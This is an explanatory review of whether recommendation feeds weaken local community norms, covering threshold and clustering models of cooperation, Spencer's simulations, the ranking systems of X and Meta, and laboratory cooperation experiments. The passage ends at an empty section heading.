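# Recommendation Algorithms, Viral Content and Local Community Norms: Evidence and Design Trade-offs

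## Community norms and the feeds that reach them

A community norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow largely because they see others follow it and expect disapproval if they do not. Examples include queuing at a bus stop and the common practice on repair forums of reporting which advice fixed the machine. A local community is a group whose members interact mostly with one another, whether in a village or on a web forum. Recommendation algorithms choose and order the posts, accounts or groups a user sees. On the largest platforms, much of what they recommend comes from people the user does not follow. Researchers in network science, economics and computing have asked whether this outside content weakens local communities' norms, and whether changes to the platforms could protect them.

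### How a norm holds

For a practice to be a norm, people must both follow it and approve of it. Most members of a repair forum may drink coffee while they type, but this is only a habit because nobody minds if others drink tea. Most may also admire anyone who writes an illustrated guide after a repair, but this is an ideal because hardly anyone does it. Reporting the fix is a norm because members usually do it, expect it of each other and complain when someone doesn't. The gap between what people do and what they approve of can be harder to see when members all follow a rule they privately dislike because each believes the others care about it.

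Reporting back takes ten minutes and mostly helps strangers who search the forum later. Someone who takes the advice and disappears is defecting, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing, or breaking a cooperative norm. Observation keeps defection rare, since new members read old threads, see that most end with a report, and conclude that reporting back is normal. Reputation helps too, because regulars remember who disappeared last time and answer that person more slowly. Members also impose sanctions, usually mild ones such as publicly asking, "So what was it in the end?" All of this depends on the same people meeting repeatedly and talking to each other. If Ben helps Ana and Ana disappears, Carla will hold it against her only if Carla saw the thread or heard about it from Ben.

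Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if enough of the people they observe do so. How many is enough depends on the person's threshold, the share of observed others who must act in some way before that person does the same. Thresholds tie people's choices together. One member stops reporting back, a second sees this and stops too, and now a third sees two defectors. A chain of this kind, in which each person's change of behaviour causes others to change theirs, is a cascade. (Writers on social media also use the word for a chain of reshares, which is a different thing: a post can pass through a million hands without changing how any of those people treat their neighbours.)

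### Six people and seven ties

Ana, Ben and Carla all know one another, as do Dev, Ema and Finn. Carla also knows Dev. Their link is a long tie, meaning that they have no contacts in common. "Long" doesn't refer to physical distance, and the two may live next door to each other.

The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a person's contacts who are also in contact with each other, averaged over everyone. It ranges from 0 to 1. Ana has two contacts, Ben and Carla, and they know each other, so she scores 1, as do Ben, Ema and Finn. Carla has three contacts, and only one of the three possible pairs among them (Ana and Ben) is in contact, so she scores 1/3, as does Dev. The average over all six people is about 0.78.

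Now suppose Ana and Ben lose touch, as do Ema and Finn, while Ana forms a tie with Ema and Ben forms one with Finn. There are still seven ties, and everyone has as many contacts as before. But no triangles remain, so the clustering coefficient is zero and every tie is long.

Suppose that each person stops reporting fixes once at least half of their contacts have stopped, and that Dev stops for reasons of his own. In the two triangles, Ema and Finn follow him because he is one of the two people each of them observes. Only one of Carla's three contacts has stopped, so she keeps reporting, and so do Ana and Ben. In the rewired network, Ema and Finn still follow Dev, but Ana now observes Ema and Ben observes Finn. Half of each one's contacts have stopped, so Ana and Ben stop too. This leaves Carla with no cooperating contacts, and she stops as well. The example illustrates the worry about feeds,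 and it is close to Spencer's model, in which cooperation collapses as local ties become distant ones.

Whether clustering protects a norm or speeds its replacement depends heavily on the threshold, though. If people defect only when more than half of their contacts have, and Dev and Ema both start out defecting, Finn sees two defectors out of two in the triangles and joins them. In the rewired network nobody else defects, because no one who still cooperates sees more than half of their contacts defecting, so here clustering helps defection spread. When people adopt a behaviour only after seeing it in several contacts, its spread is called complex contagion. Clustered ties suit it because they show one person the same behaviour more than once.

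### How a feed goes from candidates to a ranked list

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can reach a reader. In a subscription model, people see what the accounts they follow have posted. In a network model, they also see what those accounts reshare, which is roughly how Twitter worked until 2016. In an algorithmic model, they see whatever the system predicts they will engage with, whoever wrote it. Real platforms mix all three, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic model. The shift from network to algorithm matters for norms because it removes the resharer, someone the reader chose to follow and could ask about the post or tease for sharing it.

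X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so its feed is the easiest to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from followed accounts and the rest out-of-network, meaning from accounts or groups the user has not chosen to follow. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A model then predicts how the user will respond to each remaining post, and the system sorts the posts by score, filters again, and mixes in advertisements and suggested accounts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 version started with roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them out-of-network.

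In the description that X (2026) released with its May 2026 code, the search for outside posts covers a global corpus. The system turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a string of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Posts from followed accounts join the same pool, and one model scores them all:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

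X's system predicts how likely a reader is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering on it, and ranks posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. This is engagement ranking, the ordering of content by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, comment or share. The sum has no term for whether the author and reader belong to the same community, although X does supply the system with data on mutual follows.

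A hypothetical example shows how the weights can determine whether a neighbour's post or a stranger's ranks higher. If a like counts 1 and a reply 5, a neighbour's post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15, while a stranger's more provocative post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.19. But Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code multiplies out-of-network scores by a default of 0.75, which lowers the stranger's score to 0.14, just below the neighbour's. X published the reply weight of 5 in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives the earlier weight as 13.5, and with that weight the stranger's post ranks higher even after the discount, by 0.33 to 0.24. X can override the 0.75 in the running system, and all thirty ranking weights in the 2025 release default to zero, so outsiders cannot determine from that release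 alone how often strangers' posts outrank neighbours'.

According to Meta, Facebook first collects posts from the user's friends, Groups and followed Pages, runs more than 100 prediction models on them, and orders them by a "relevance score". It adds recommended posts from strangers only after this ranking, and then adds advertisements. Facebook users can also open a tab that shows the newest posts first, and X has a chronological "Following" feed.

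The choice of feed changes what people see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarizing content in X's "For You" feed than in its "Following" feed. The two feeds differ in both whose posts they include and how they order them, so the gap could come from posts by accounts users don't follow, from the ranking, or from both.

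### How much viewing still goes to friends

The best figures on viewing time come from the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit accusing Meta of monopolising "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency on 18 November 2025, partly because, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, Meta's apps had come to focus on algorithm-suggested videos instead of friends' posts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) draws on Meta's internal data for January 2025. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) has newer figures, but only for Facebook's main feed, and its *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) provides an early comparison.

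| What the figure counts | Date | Friends' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' time on Facebook | January 2025 | 17% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Americans' time on Instagram | January 2025 | 7% | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Views in Facebook's feed, US, without ads | April–June 2026 | 20.2% | Meta |
| Posts people see in Facebook's feed (friends and family) | 2021 | 57% | Meta |

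These rows do not form a single trend line. A glance and a minute's reading each count as one view, and Meta has changed its categories since 2021. According to the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, Meta also assigns a post that fits several categories to whichever comes first on a list that starts with recommended content. The trend is clearer in the court's data. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

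In the second quarter of 2026, unconnected posts, Meta's term for out-of-network content, made up 36.6% of US feed views, down from 39.0% the quarter before. Posts from Groups that users had joined made up 14.6%. The Groups figure may be the most relevant to community norms, though Groups can range from forty allotment holders to a million strangers. People are also spending more time on recommended video. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports that ranking changes in the third quarter raised time spent on Instagram's short videos by over 4%.

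Users' own choices also contributed to these changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that people had turned from public posting to private messages and group chats, that old friend lists had gone stale, and that Meta had fewer friends' posts left to show. A group chat is almost as clustered as a network can be. Some local observation has therefore moved to places that feed statistics don't cover, so 17% is a poor estimate of how much of a person's social influence is still local.

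### The concern as four premises

The argument that recommendation endangers community norms has four premises:

1. Norms hold because people observe those close to them in the network.
2. Recommendation adds influence from distant people.
3. Enough distant influence sets off defection.
4. More clustering would prevent it.

Local observation matters for a rule like reporting the fix. It probably matters less for rules that people also learn from their parents, the law or a religion, and a feed may have little effect on those.

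The viewing figures show that people see strangers' posts, but not that those posts influence them. Someone who watches forty dance clips, for example, has not seen anybody fail to report a fix. To influence a viewer, a stranger's post has to show the behaviour in question, or an attitude to it, and the viewer has to include that stranger among the "others" whose conduct they go by. Whether viewers include strangers in this way is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary from norm to norm.

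How much distant influence it takes to change a local norm depends on people's thresholds for changing their behavior, which a network diagram doesn't show. It also depends on what the strangers in the feed are doing. If many of them conscientiously reported their repairs, the feed would presumably strengthen a local norm of reporting repairs.

The claim about clustering does not follow from the rest. Even if distant influence breaks norms, clustering may not be the remedy, because tight groups can spread a defection as well as stop one, as with Finn. Clustering also has drawbacks. A closed circle lacks the news, job leads and help that long ties bring, and it can preserve cruel norms as firmly as kind ones.

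### Outsiders, outside content and moving ties

Discussions of "the algorithm" and communities often run together three things that work differently.

Outsiders may enter the community. For example, when a Reddit forum reaches the site's front page, people who have never read its rules can start posting. Members can see, answer and penalize them, and moderators can close the forum to newcomers.

Outside content may reach a forum's members even when no outsiders enter the forum. The forum looks the same as it did last week, but its members have spent their evenings watching people elsewhere live by other standards. The influence is one-way, because the people they watch will never notice whether they report a fix.

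Members' ties may instead move outside the community, as they follow new accounts, spend their time with new contacts, and no longer watch each other. This could weaken a norm even if every new contact behaved well, because fewer people would remain to notice a lapse. The relevant feature is account suggestions, which can either weaken or strengthen local ties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes that TikTok uses people's phone contacts to recommend accounts, which may rebuild local ties.

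In the drawing of six people, an arriving outsider is a seventh person, outside content is a one-way link to Ana, and moving ties rewire the drawing. Evidence about any one of these is weak evidence about the others. The remedies also differ, since a waiting period for new accounts does not affect what members watch at home.

### What would count as erosion

Suppose that 100 people a month ask the forum for help and 80 of them report back. A viral post then brings 100 newcomers who ask for help, of whom 20 report back. The forum's overall rate falls from 80% to 50%, even though established members behave as they did before. The drop is temporary if the newcomers leave and the rate returns to 80%. But established members now see a rate of 50%, and some of them may stop reporting back when so few others do.

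Erosion means that established members comply less than before, that similar communities without the surge show no such fall, and that the fall lasts after the crowd has gone. A drop in average compliance or a week of rudeness is not enough to show it. The case is stronger if members have also stopped expecting a report and asking for one.

Members may welcome even a lasting fall in compliance. In a village where women need a male relative's permission to travel, many men and women may privately dislike the rule but assume that their neighbours support it. If outside programmes or posts get them talking, they may discover that support was thin and abandon the rule. By every measure of compliance the norm has collapsed, but calling this erosion would side with the rule against the people who lived under it. Researchers can distinguish erosion from welcome change only by asking members privately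 what they think of it, including those who suffered under the old rule and those who have since left. Members will often disagree. A study that reports only the compliance rate can't show whether anything went wrong.

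## A model of cooperation collapsing as local ties become distant ones

Researchers would find it hard to test whether clustered ties protect a norm in a real community, because they can't change who is connected to whom without changing anything else, but they can do this easily in a simulation. In *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, the mathematician Gwen Spencer (2018) started with simulated societies in which everyone cooperated, gradually replaced local ties with random ones, and measured how many people had to defect at once before cooperation collapsed. More clustered societies generally withstood larger shocks, but only above a certain level of clustering, and only if people expected a fair amount of cooperation from their neighbours.

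### The rule, the shock and the rewiring

Everyone in the basic model is a conditional cooperator with the same threshold, h. They all choose at the same time, round after round, by looking at what their neighbours in the network did in the round before:

cooperate next round if (cooperating neighbours) ≥ h × (all neighbours)

With h = 0.6, a person with nine neighbours cooperates if at least six of them do. Nobody in the model weighs what they stand to lose, remembers who defected or knows what happens beyond their own neighbours.

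Spencer then shocks the population by making a randomly chosen share of people defect for six rounds, whatever their neighbours do. The shock represents something like a famine or a recession, when people who would never normally steal begin to. Afterwards the chosen people follow the same rule as everyone else, and the simulation runs until the number of cooperators settles, usually within another five or ten rounds. Spencer counts the result as a catastrophic collapse if fewer than 15% of people are then cooperating. Spencer acknowledges that the 15% line is somewhat arbitrary, but a 30% line gives similar trends.

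The society starts as separate cliques, groups in which everybody has a tie to everybody else, so its clustering coefficient is 1. Spencer then goes through the ties one at a time and, with probability p, keeps one end of the tie and replaces the other with a person drawn at random from the whole society. This lowers clustering without changing the total number of ties, although some people gain contacts and others lose them.

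### A 40% shock in cliques and in a random network

Suppose that h is 0.6, that 50 people live in five cliques of ten, and that 40% of them start defecting.

Cooperation survives in a clique with three defectors. Each of the other seven members sees six cooperators among nine neighbours, which is just enough to keep them cooperating. When the shock ends, the three defectors see seven cooperators and rejoin. With four defectors, the other six members each see only five cooperators, so they all stop cooperating. When the shock ends, there are no cooperators left for anyone to follow.

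If each person has an independent 40% chance of defecting, the binomial formula gives the chance that a clique of ten has at most three defectors:

0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ + 120 × 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.38

So about 38% of cliques survive. The chance that all five fail is 0.62⁵, or about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance that at least one survives. One clique is 20% of the society, enough to stay above the 15% line.

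The binomial figure is an approximation, because Spencer shocks an exact number of people. With exactly 20 defectors among 50 people, all five cliques fail only if each happens to get exactly four, and the chance of that is under 1%. With 19 defectors it can't happen at all. The same counting works for the other thresholds Spencer tried:

| Threshold h | Cooperating neighbours needed, out of 9 | Defectors a clique of ten survives | Smallest shock that could topple all five cliques |
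|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 10% |

Now suppose all 50 people have nine contacts each, drawn at random. A mean-field approximation treats each person's contacts as a random sample of the whole society. After the shock, 60% of people are cooperating, and the chance that at least six of a person's nine contacts are cooperating is about 48%. Only the 60% whom the shock missed are free to choose, so cooperation falls to 0.6 × 0.48, or about 29%. It falls to about 1% in the next round, then almost to zero. By the same approximation, cooperation in this network would survive a 10% shock but not a 20% one.

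The average clique gets four defectors, which is enough to end cooperation within it, so clustering doesn't help the average group. Cooperation survives in the society because defectors are spread unevenly. Some cliques get only two or three, and their members interact only with one another. In the random network, a person may also have few defecting contacts, but their cooperating contacts are connected to people with more defectors around them and soon defect too.

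"Survival" overstates the result, since about 62% of people in the binomial example end up defecting even in the clustered society. Spencer argues that the remaining cooperators could help the norm grow back. This is plausible, but the model doesn't show it. Someone in a collapsed clique with no outside ties never sees a cooperator again, so they have no reason to start cooperating.

### Where the protection begins

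Spencer ran the full simulation with 50 people in five cliques and with 200 people in twenty, gradually rewiring both. As clustering increased, the shock needed for collapse barely changed at first, then rose roughly linearly past a certain point. With 50 people, the rise began at a clustering coefficient of about 0.35 for h = 0.6 and about 0.75 for h = 0.8. With 200 people, the pattern was the same, although the rise for h = 0.8 began nearer 0.65. Demanding people therefore need a very clustered society before clustering helps them, but beyond that point each increase helps them more.

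The line flattened below h = 0.5, and the protection vanished at the lowest thresholds. If people keep cooperating as long as one in ten of their neighbours does, cooperation survives large shocks in almost any network.

Spencer also used a real network of 1,421 people who sat on the boards of Norwegian public companies, with a tie between any two who shared a board. Here too the shock needed for collapse stayed level at first and then rose with clustering, and the turning point was higher for higher thresholds. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on neat cliques of equal size, though the network was a favourable test because each board is a clique by construction. Spencer simulated the directors' cooperation and defection.

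### Moody cooperators

In laboratory games, people's choices depend on both their neighbours' last moves and their own. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to cooperate again than someone who has just defected, even when both see the same behaviour around them. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) traces it to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have worked well for them. Of the learning rules it compares, only reinforcement learning made moody conditional cooperation stable.

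Spencer captures moods by giving each person two thresholds, one for carrying on cooperating and a higher one for coming back after a defection.

| Type | Share of neighbours needed to keep cooperating | Share needed to return after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 90% |
| Generous | 10% | 40% |
| Stingy | 80% | 110%, so never |

With moods, a temporary shock can permanently reduce cooperation. In a clique of ten base types, forcing two to defect doesn't make the other eight defect, because each still sees seven cooperators out of nine. But when the shock ends, each of the two sees eight cooperators out of nine, or 89%, just short of the 90% needed to cooperate again. Both keep defecting, whereas under the simpler rule both would have resumed cooperating.

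When everyone was a base type, clustering gave strong protection against collapse. Replacing base types with generous ones weakened that protection, and in the Norwegian network it was slight even when only 20% were generous. Adding stingy types left the protection in place but made collapse much easier. With 200 people, 20% of them stingy, a 30% shock caused collapse unless the clustering coefficient was above about 0.7. The effect of stinginess levelled off early, and a society with 60% stingy types behaved almost like one in which everyone was stingy.

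Other work on moody cooperators suggests the opposite. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) models the mix of people seen in experiments: a majority of moody cooperators, some who mostly defected and a few who mostly cooperated. With that mix, network structure made no difference to cooperation. Spencer responds to such findings, and to a well-known laboratory study by Suri and Watts, by arguing that the networks had too little clustering, or the games too many early defectors, for any structure to help. This is a fair defence of the model, but it implies that the protection appears only under fairly special conditions.

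A more basic doubt is whether people react to their neighbours strongly enough to cause a cascade. According to *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), players in repeated cooperation games respond only weakly to those around them, and much of their chance of cooperating does not depend on what their neighbours do. In Spencer's basic model, a single neighbour's defection can move a person from certain cooperation to certain defection. If real responses are weaker and more gradual, both the collapse and the protection against it should be smaller.

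### What changes when people copy success

Many simulations of cooperation use a different rule of behaviour, in which people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and then copy those who earned more than they did. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Clustering can help cooperation under this rule because cooperators surrounded by other cooperators earn well, and others copy them.

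This protection tends to fail suddenly. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, compared 10,000 players on a grid, each tied to the eight players around them, with 10,000 players who each had eight random contacts. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and the temptation was what a defector earned from a cooperator. In the random network, cooperation was about 92% up to a temptation of 1.10, then fell to 19% by 1.45. On the grid, which is far more clustered, cooperation stayed high until about 1.55, then dropped to 43% at 1.60 and practically zero at 1.67.

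Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, found the same pattern in networks where a few people have very many contacts. In the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated up to a temptation of 2, but almost all cooperation disappeared before 2.5. In unclustered networks, cooperation declined gradually. If real norms behave like this, a high rate of compliance in a close-knit community gives little indication of how close its norms are to collapse.

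Cooperation also does not rise steadily with clustering. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, built networks in which everyone had the same number of contacts and only the clustering varied. When half the players started as cooperators, the fully ordered networks ended with more cooperation than the fully random ones, but cooperation changed unevenly between those extremes. In networks that began as a ring, rewiring a few ties cut cooperation abruptly, because a group of cooperators on a ring can grow only at its two ends and a few changed ties can block both.

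When only 10% of players started as cooperators, cooperation survived more often in random networks than in ordered ones. A group of three cooperators is vulnerable on a clustered grid because a neighboring defector may be linked to two or three of them and earn more than any of them. In a random network, a defector is usually linked to only one.

Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, found nearly the reverse of Spencer's result. They asked whether one cooperator appearing at random is more likely to take over a population than one defector would be. In a single clique it is not, however large the benefit of cooperation, because everyone has the same neighbours and a defector receives the same help as the cooperators without giving any. When a single tie joins two cliques, the cooperator has the better chance if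 the benefit is large enough relative to what the helper gives up. The ratio needed grows with the square of the clique's size, or only in proportion to the size if the link runs through two go-betweens. A few long ties between tight groups therefore help cooperation in this model.

Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Fotouhi and colleagues ask how cooperation can take hold from almost nothing, while Spencer asks whether a norm that everyone already follows can survive. A forum with an established habit of reporting fixes is closer to Spencer's case. But the outcome also depends on how members decide what to do. If they noticed that people who never report back get just as much help, and copied them, keeping the group closed would do little to protect the norm.

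Group size also matters. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Kleineberg, 2017) reports simulations in which people also tended to copy higher earners. Groups of cooperators lasted best when they had more than about 1,000 members, average clustering was above 0.5, and a few very well-connected people didn't dominate the network. A large group has fewer ties across its border for its size, and those ties are where defectors can profit. Spencer's cliques of ten have no such border until the rewiring begins, so that model probably overstates how well small groups sustain cooperation.

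### Clustering as a channel for gossip

The simulated people in Spencer's model count defectors without tracking who they are. In a real community, clustering may do more good by spreading information about a particular person.

*Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (David-Barrett, 2022) modelled this on every possible network of ten people with four contacts each. There are 59 such networks, with clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.7. One person in each was a cheat. Before each meeting, people considered their own experience of the other person and their trusted friends' opinions, and cheated if they expected the other person to cheat. The outcome was the number of meetings before cooperating became more beneficial than cheating.

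That number fell as clustering rose. Above a clustering coefficient of about 0.3, it was below one per person, so cheating became a losing strategy before the cheat had met all four contacts. Gossip in this model travels only within triangles. David-Barrett adds that in experiments, clustering alone doesn't necessarily promote cooperation, but it can do so strongly when people can form reputations. This may be the better argument for local ties, but it applies only where members can recognise one another.

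### Unequal thresholds and occasional slips

Spencer's basic model gives everyone the same threshold, which hides how varied thresholds can make cooperation more fragile. In a clique of ten, seven people might have a threshold of 0.6 and the others 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If one of the seven is forced to defect, the person at 0.9 sees eight cooperators out of nine, which isn't enough, and stops cooperating. The person at 0.8 then sees seven and stops, and the person at 0.7 sees six and stops. The remaining six people each see only five cooperators out of nine, so they stop too. If everyone had a threshold of 0.6, the clique would have survived three forced defections.

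Measured thresholds vary a lot. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) offered 399 people a series of gambles presented as products, and asked whether they would take each one if between zero and four of their four peers had. The number of peers people needed ranged from none to all four. Among those willing to adopt at all, the average rose from 0.3 for a product with clearly good odds to 1.8 for one with even odds. In simulated networks using these thresholds, long ties often helped a product spread and never hindered it. However, the participants were using their peers' choices to judge the value of a gamble, and following a norm under the threat of disapproval may work differently.

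Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, modelled people who sometimes applied a fixed threshold and sometimes acted on what they had learned from past rewards. When the threshold was three cooperating neighbours out of four, applying it occasionally raised cooperation. Cooperation dropped abruptly from 75% to 25% once people applied the threshold about 33% of the time, and vanished once they applied it about 41% of the time. The ties in the model never changed, so a sudden collapse in a real community needn't mean that its network has changed.

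In Spencer's model, long ties endanger cooperation because the shock starts defection everywhere at once instead of in one place. Long ties are otherwise supposed to be poor carriers of complex contagion. With h = 0.6, a person with nine neighbours defects only after four of them have, so one distant defector isn't enough.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that long ties can speed up even a contagion with a single starting point, provided that people occasionally adopt a behaviour when fewer neighbours have adopted it than they normally require. In the model, the behaviour starts with two adjacent people on a ring, and others normally adopt it only after two of their neighbours have. Replacing the first few local ties with long ones slows the spread. But in a network of 1,000 people, the behaviour spreads faster through a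 thoroughly rewired network than through the clustered one if someone with only one adopting neighbour has at least a 0.74% chance of adopting it. If defection spreads in the same way, this result supports Spencer's conclusion for a different reason.

### How far rewiring resembles a feed

Rewiring removes a local tie for each distant one it creates, whereas a feed mostly adds content and leaves existing ties in place. In the model, whether local ties are kept makes a large difference.

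A person with h = 0.6 cooperates as long as at least 60% of their neighbours do. If all nine of their local contacts cooperate, a feed can add six defecting strangers, whom the person counts as full neighbours, without changing their behaviour, because nine out of fifteen is exactly 60%. A seventh makes the person defect. If three of the local contacts are already defecting, two defecting strangers are enough. Strangers can also preserve cooperation. In a clique of ten with four defectors, cooperation would normally collapse because each remaining cooperator sees only five of their nine contacts cooperating. If the feed shows each of them one cooperating stranger, the count becomes six out of ten and they keep cooperating.

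This depends on people responding to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted a behavior, rather than the number. As Eckles and colleagues point out, an extra tie can slow a contagion if people respond to the fraction, but can only speed it up if they respond to the number. If someone stops cooperating after seeing four defectors, however many cooperators they also see, then seeing more people can only make them more likely to stop. It is unknown whether readers scrolling past strangers respond to the fraction or the number.

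Rewiring in Spencer's model most closely matches the case in which members' ties move outside the community, but even this match is loose. All ties in the model run both ways, unlike a tie to a stranger in a video. The distant contacts also belong to the same society, began by cooperating and have the same threshold as everyone else. Cooperation therefore collapses in the model without any outsiders who hold other standards, and the model can't show what such outsiders would add. Other researchers have modelled recommended contacts directly.

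The damage also depends on how the defectors are distributed. Twenty defectors who fill two cliques of ten leave the other three cliques unaffected, but if the twenty are spread evenly, four to a clique, cooperation collapses in all five. Spencer leaves concentrated shocks for later work. A feed that showed the same discouraging post to a few members of every group would be closer to the even distribution, so clustering would protect cooperation less than it does against a random shock. A feed that kept such posts among people with similar tastes might have the opposite effect.

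The model also has no ranking, so each person sees every neighbour's choice once, with equal weight. Suppose instead that 90% of a community cooperates, but quarrels over the other 10% draw so many replies that they fill half of what members see. With h = 0.6, everyone would stop cooperating, even though nobody had lost a tie and only 10% had defected at the start.

The model also leaves out sanctions and moderators, which could matter as much as the shape of the network. In a clique of ten with four defectors, a moderator who removes one defector before the others react leaves each cooperator with five cooperating neighbours out of eight (62.5%), which is enough for the group to survive.

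## Laboratory tests of whether network structure sustains cooperation

Experimenters can test paid volunteers roughly as Spencer tested simulated people, by deciding who sees whom, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many cooperate. In the best-known experiments, the shape of a fixed network made no difference to cooperation. Later experimenters found that cooperation can last if it benefits others enough, or if people can drop contacts who defect.

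### One game on five networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each game had 24 players, each with five neighbours, and lasted ten rounds. In every round a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared project:

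points earned = (10 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contributed by the player and their neighbours)

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 24 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But a contributed point returns only 0.4 to the person who gives it. A player who keeps all 10 points while five neighbours contribute everything earns 30, and a lone contributor among five free riders earns 4.

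The five networks ranged from four separate cliques of six people, with a clustering coefficient of 1, to a random network with a coefficient of 0.09. Players saw what each neighbour had contributed but not which neighbours were connected to one another, so every network looked the same to an individual player. As in Spencer's model, network structure could affect players only through their neighbours' behaviour.

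Over 23 games, contributions fell similarly on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. Each network had only three to eight games, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Contributions also tended to stay high in games where they started high, which adds noise unrelated to structure. Suri and Watts make this point against an earlier experiment by Cassar, in which lightly rewired networks did worse than ordered and random ones. Most of that gap was present from the early rounds.

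To find out why structure made no difference, the researchers ran 30 more games in which four computer players contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Nearly every human had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People gave more when that neighbour contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing, so they were conditional cooperators, as Spencer's model assumes. But the effect was about as large in the random network as in the cliques. A tie between two people made their contributions more alike, so clustering reinforced free riding as well as generosity, and the two effects cancelled out.

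In another 20 games, the four full contributors sat in two adjacent pairs to test whether generosity would spread beyond their neighbours, but people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had in the all-human games. People beside two full contributors gave more than people beside none, but less than people beside one, perhaps because so much generosity nearby made free riding tempting. A threshold rule can't produce this pattern, because under such a rule an extra cooperating neighbour never makes anyone less cooperative. Suri and Watts didn't repeat these games with pairs of free riders, so defection may still spread further than cooperation.

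A much larger experiment also found no effect. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where each person had between 2 and 16. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both. However, the experiment provides little evidence about clustering. Spencer points out that the grid's clustering coefficient is zero, and estimates that the other network's was at most 0.4.

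### Too many defectors at the start?

Spencer argues that the games of Suri and Watts began with too much defection for any network to help. If a contribution of 5 points or less counts as defection, about 45% of players defected in the first round. Spencer simulated the same five networks with that share of initial defectors and a threshold of 0.8, or four of five neighbours. Spencer counted cooperation as having collapsed if 30% of players or fewer ended up cooperating, a looser definition than the usual 15%.

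| Network | Clustering coefficient | Chance of collapse, 45% defect at first | Chance of collapse, 20% defect at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 89.5% | 11% |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 91.5% | 11.5% |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 94% | 21% |
| Ring with some random ties | 0.41 | 99.5% | 64.5% |
| Random | 0.09 | 99.5% | 72% |

The calculation used for cliques of ten also gives results close to the figures for cliques here. A clique of six survives one initial defector but not two. If each person has a 45% chance of defecting at first, a clique has about a 16% chance of having at most one defector. Cooperation stays above 30% only if at least two of the four cliques survive, and the chance that fewer than two survive is about 87%. If the chance of defecting is 20%, about 66% of cliques survive, and the chance of collapse falls to about 12%.

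The 45% column shows that the null result is compatible with Spencer's model but doesn't support it. Spencer chose the threshold of 0.8 because it makes all five networks collapse. Even so, the model gives only about a 29% chance that all 23 games would collapse, which is what Spencer takes to have happened. Suri and Watts did record three games with unusually high contributions, two on the ring of near-cliques and one on the paired cliques. This is consistent with clustered networks sometimes avoiding collapse. But 15 of the 23 games took place on the three most clustered networks, so all three high-contribution games would occur on those networks about a quarter of the time by chance.

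The 20% column is a prediction that needs its own experiment. Experimenters would need a game in which only about a fifth of players begin by defecting, and would then compare cliques with random networks. To achieve this, Spencer suggests changing the rewards or showing players an inflated report of what their neighbours did in the first round. A dozen or so games on each network should be enough to detect a gap between 11% and 72%.

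Existing experiments only partly test whether network structure sustains cooperation. In Suri and Watts's experiment, generous computer players reduced initial defection, but if 45% of the 20 humans still defected at first, defectors made up about 38% of the whole group, including the computer players. Spencer also cites a later experiment in which groups of four who stayed together cooperated more than reshuffled groups for almost 20 rounds. But people who stay together also keep meeting the same partners, which alone could make them more cooperative.

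### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

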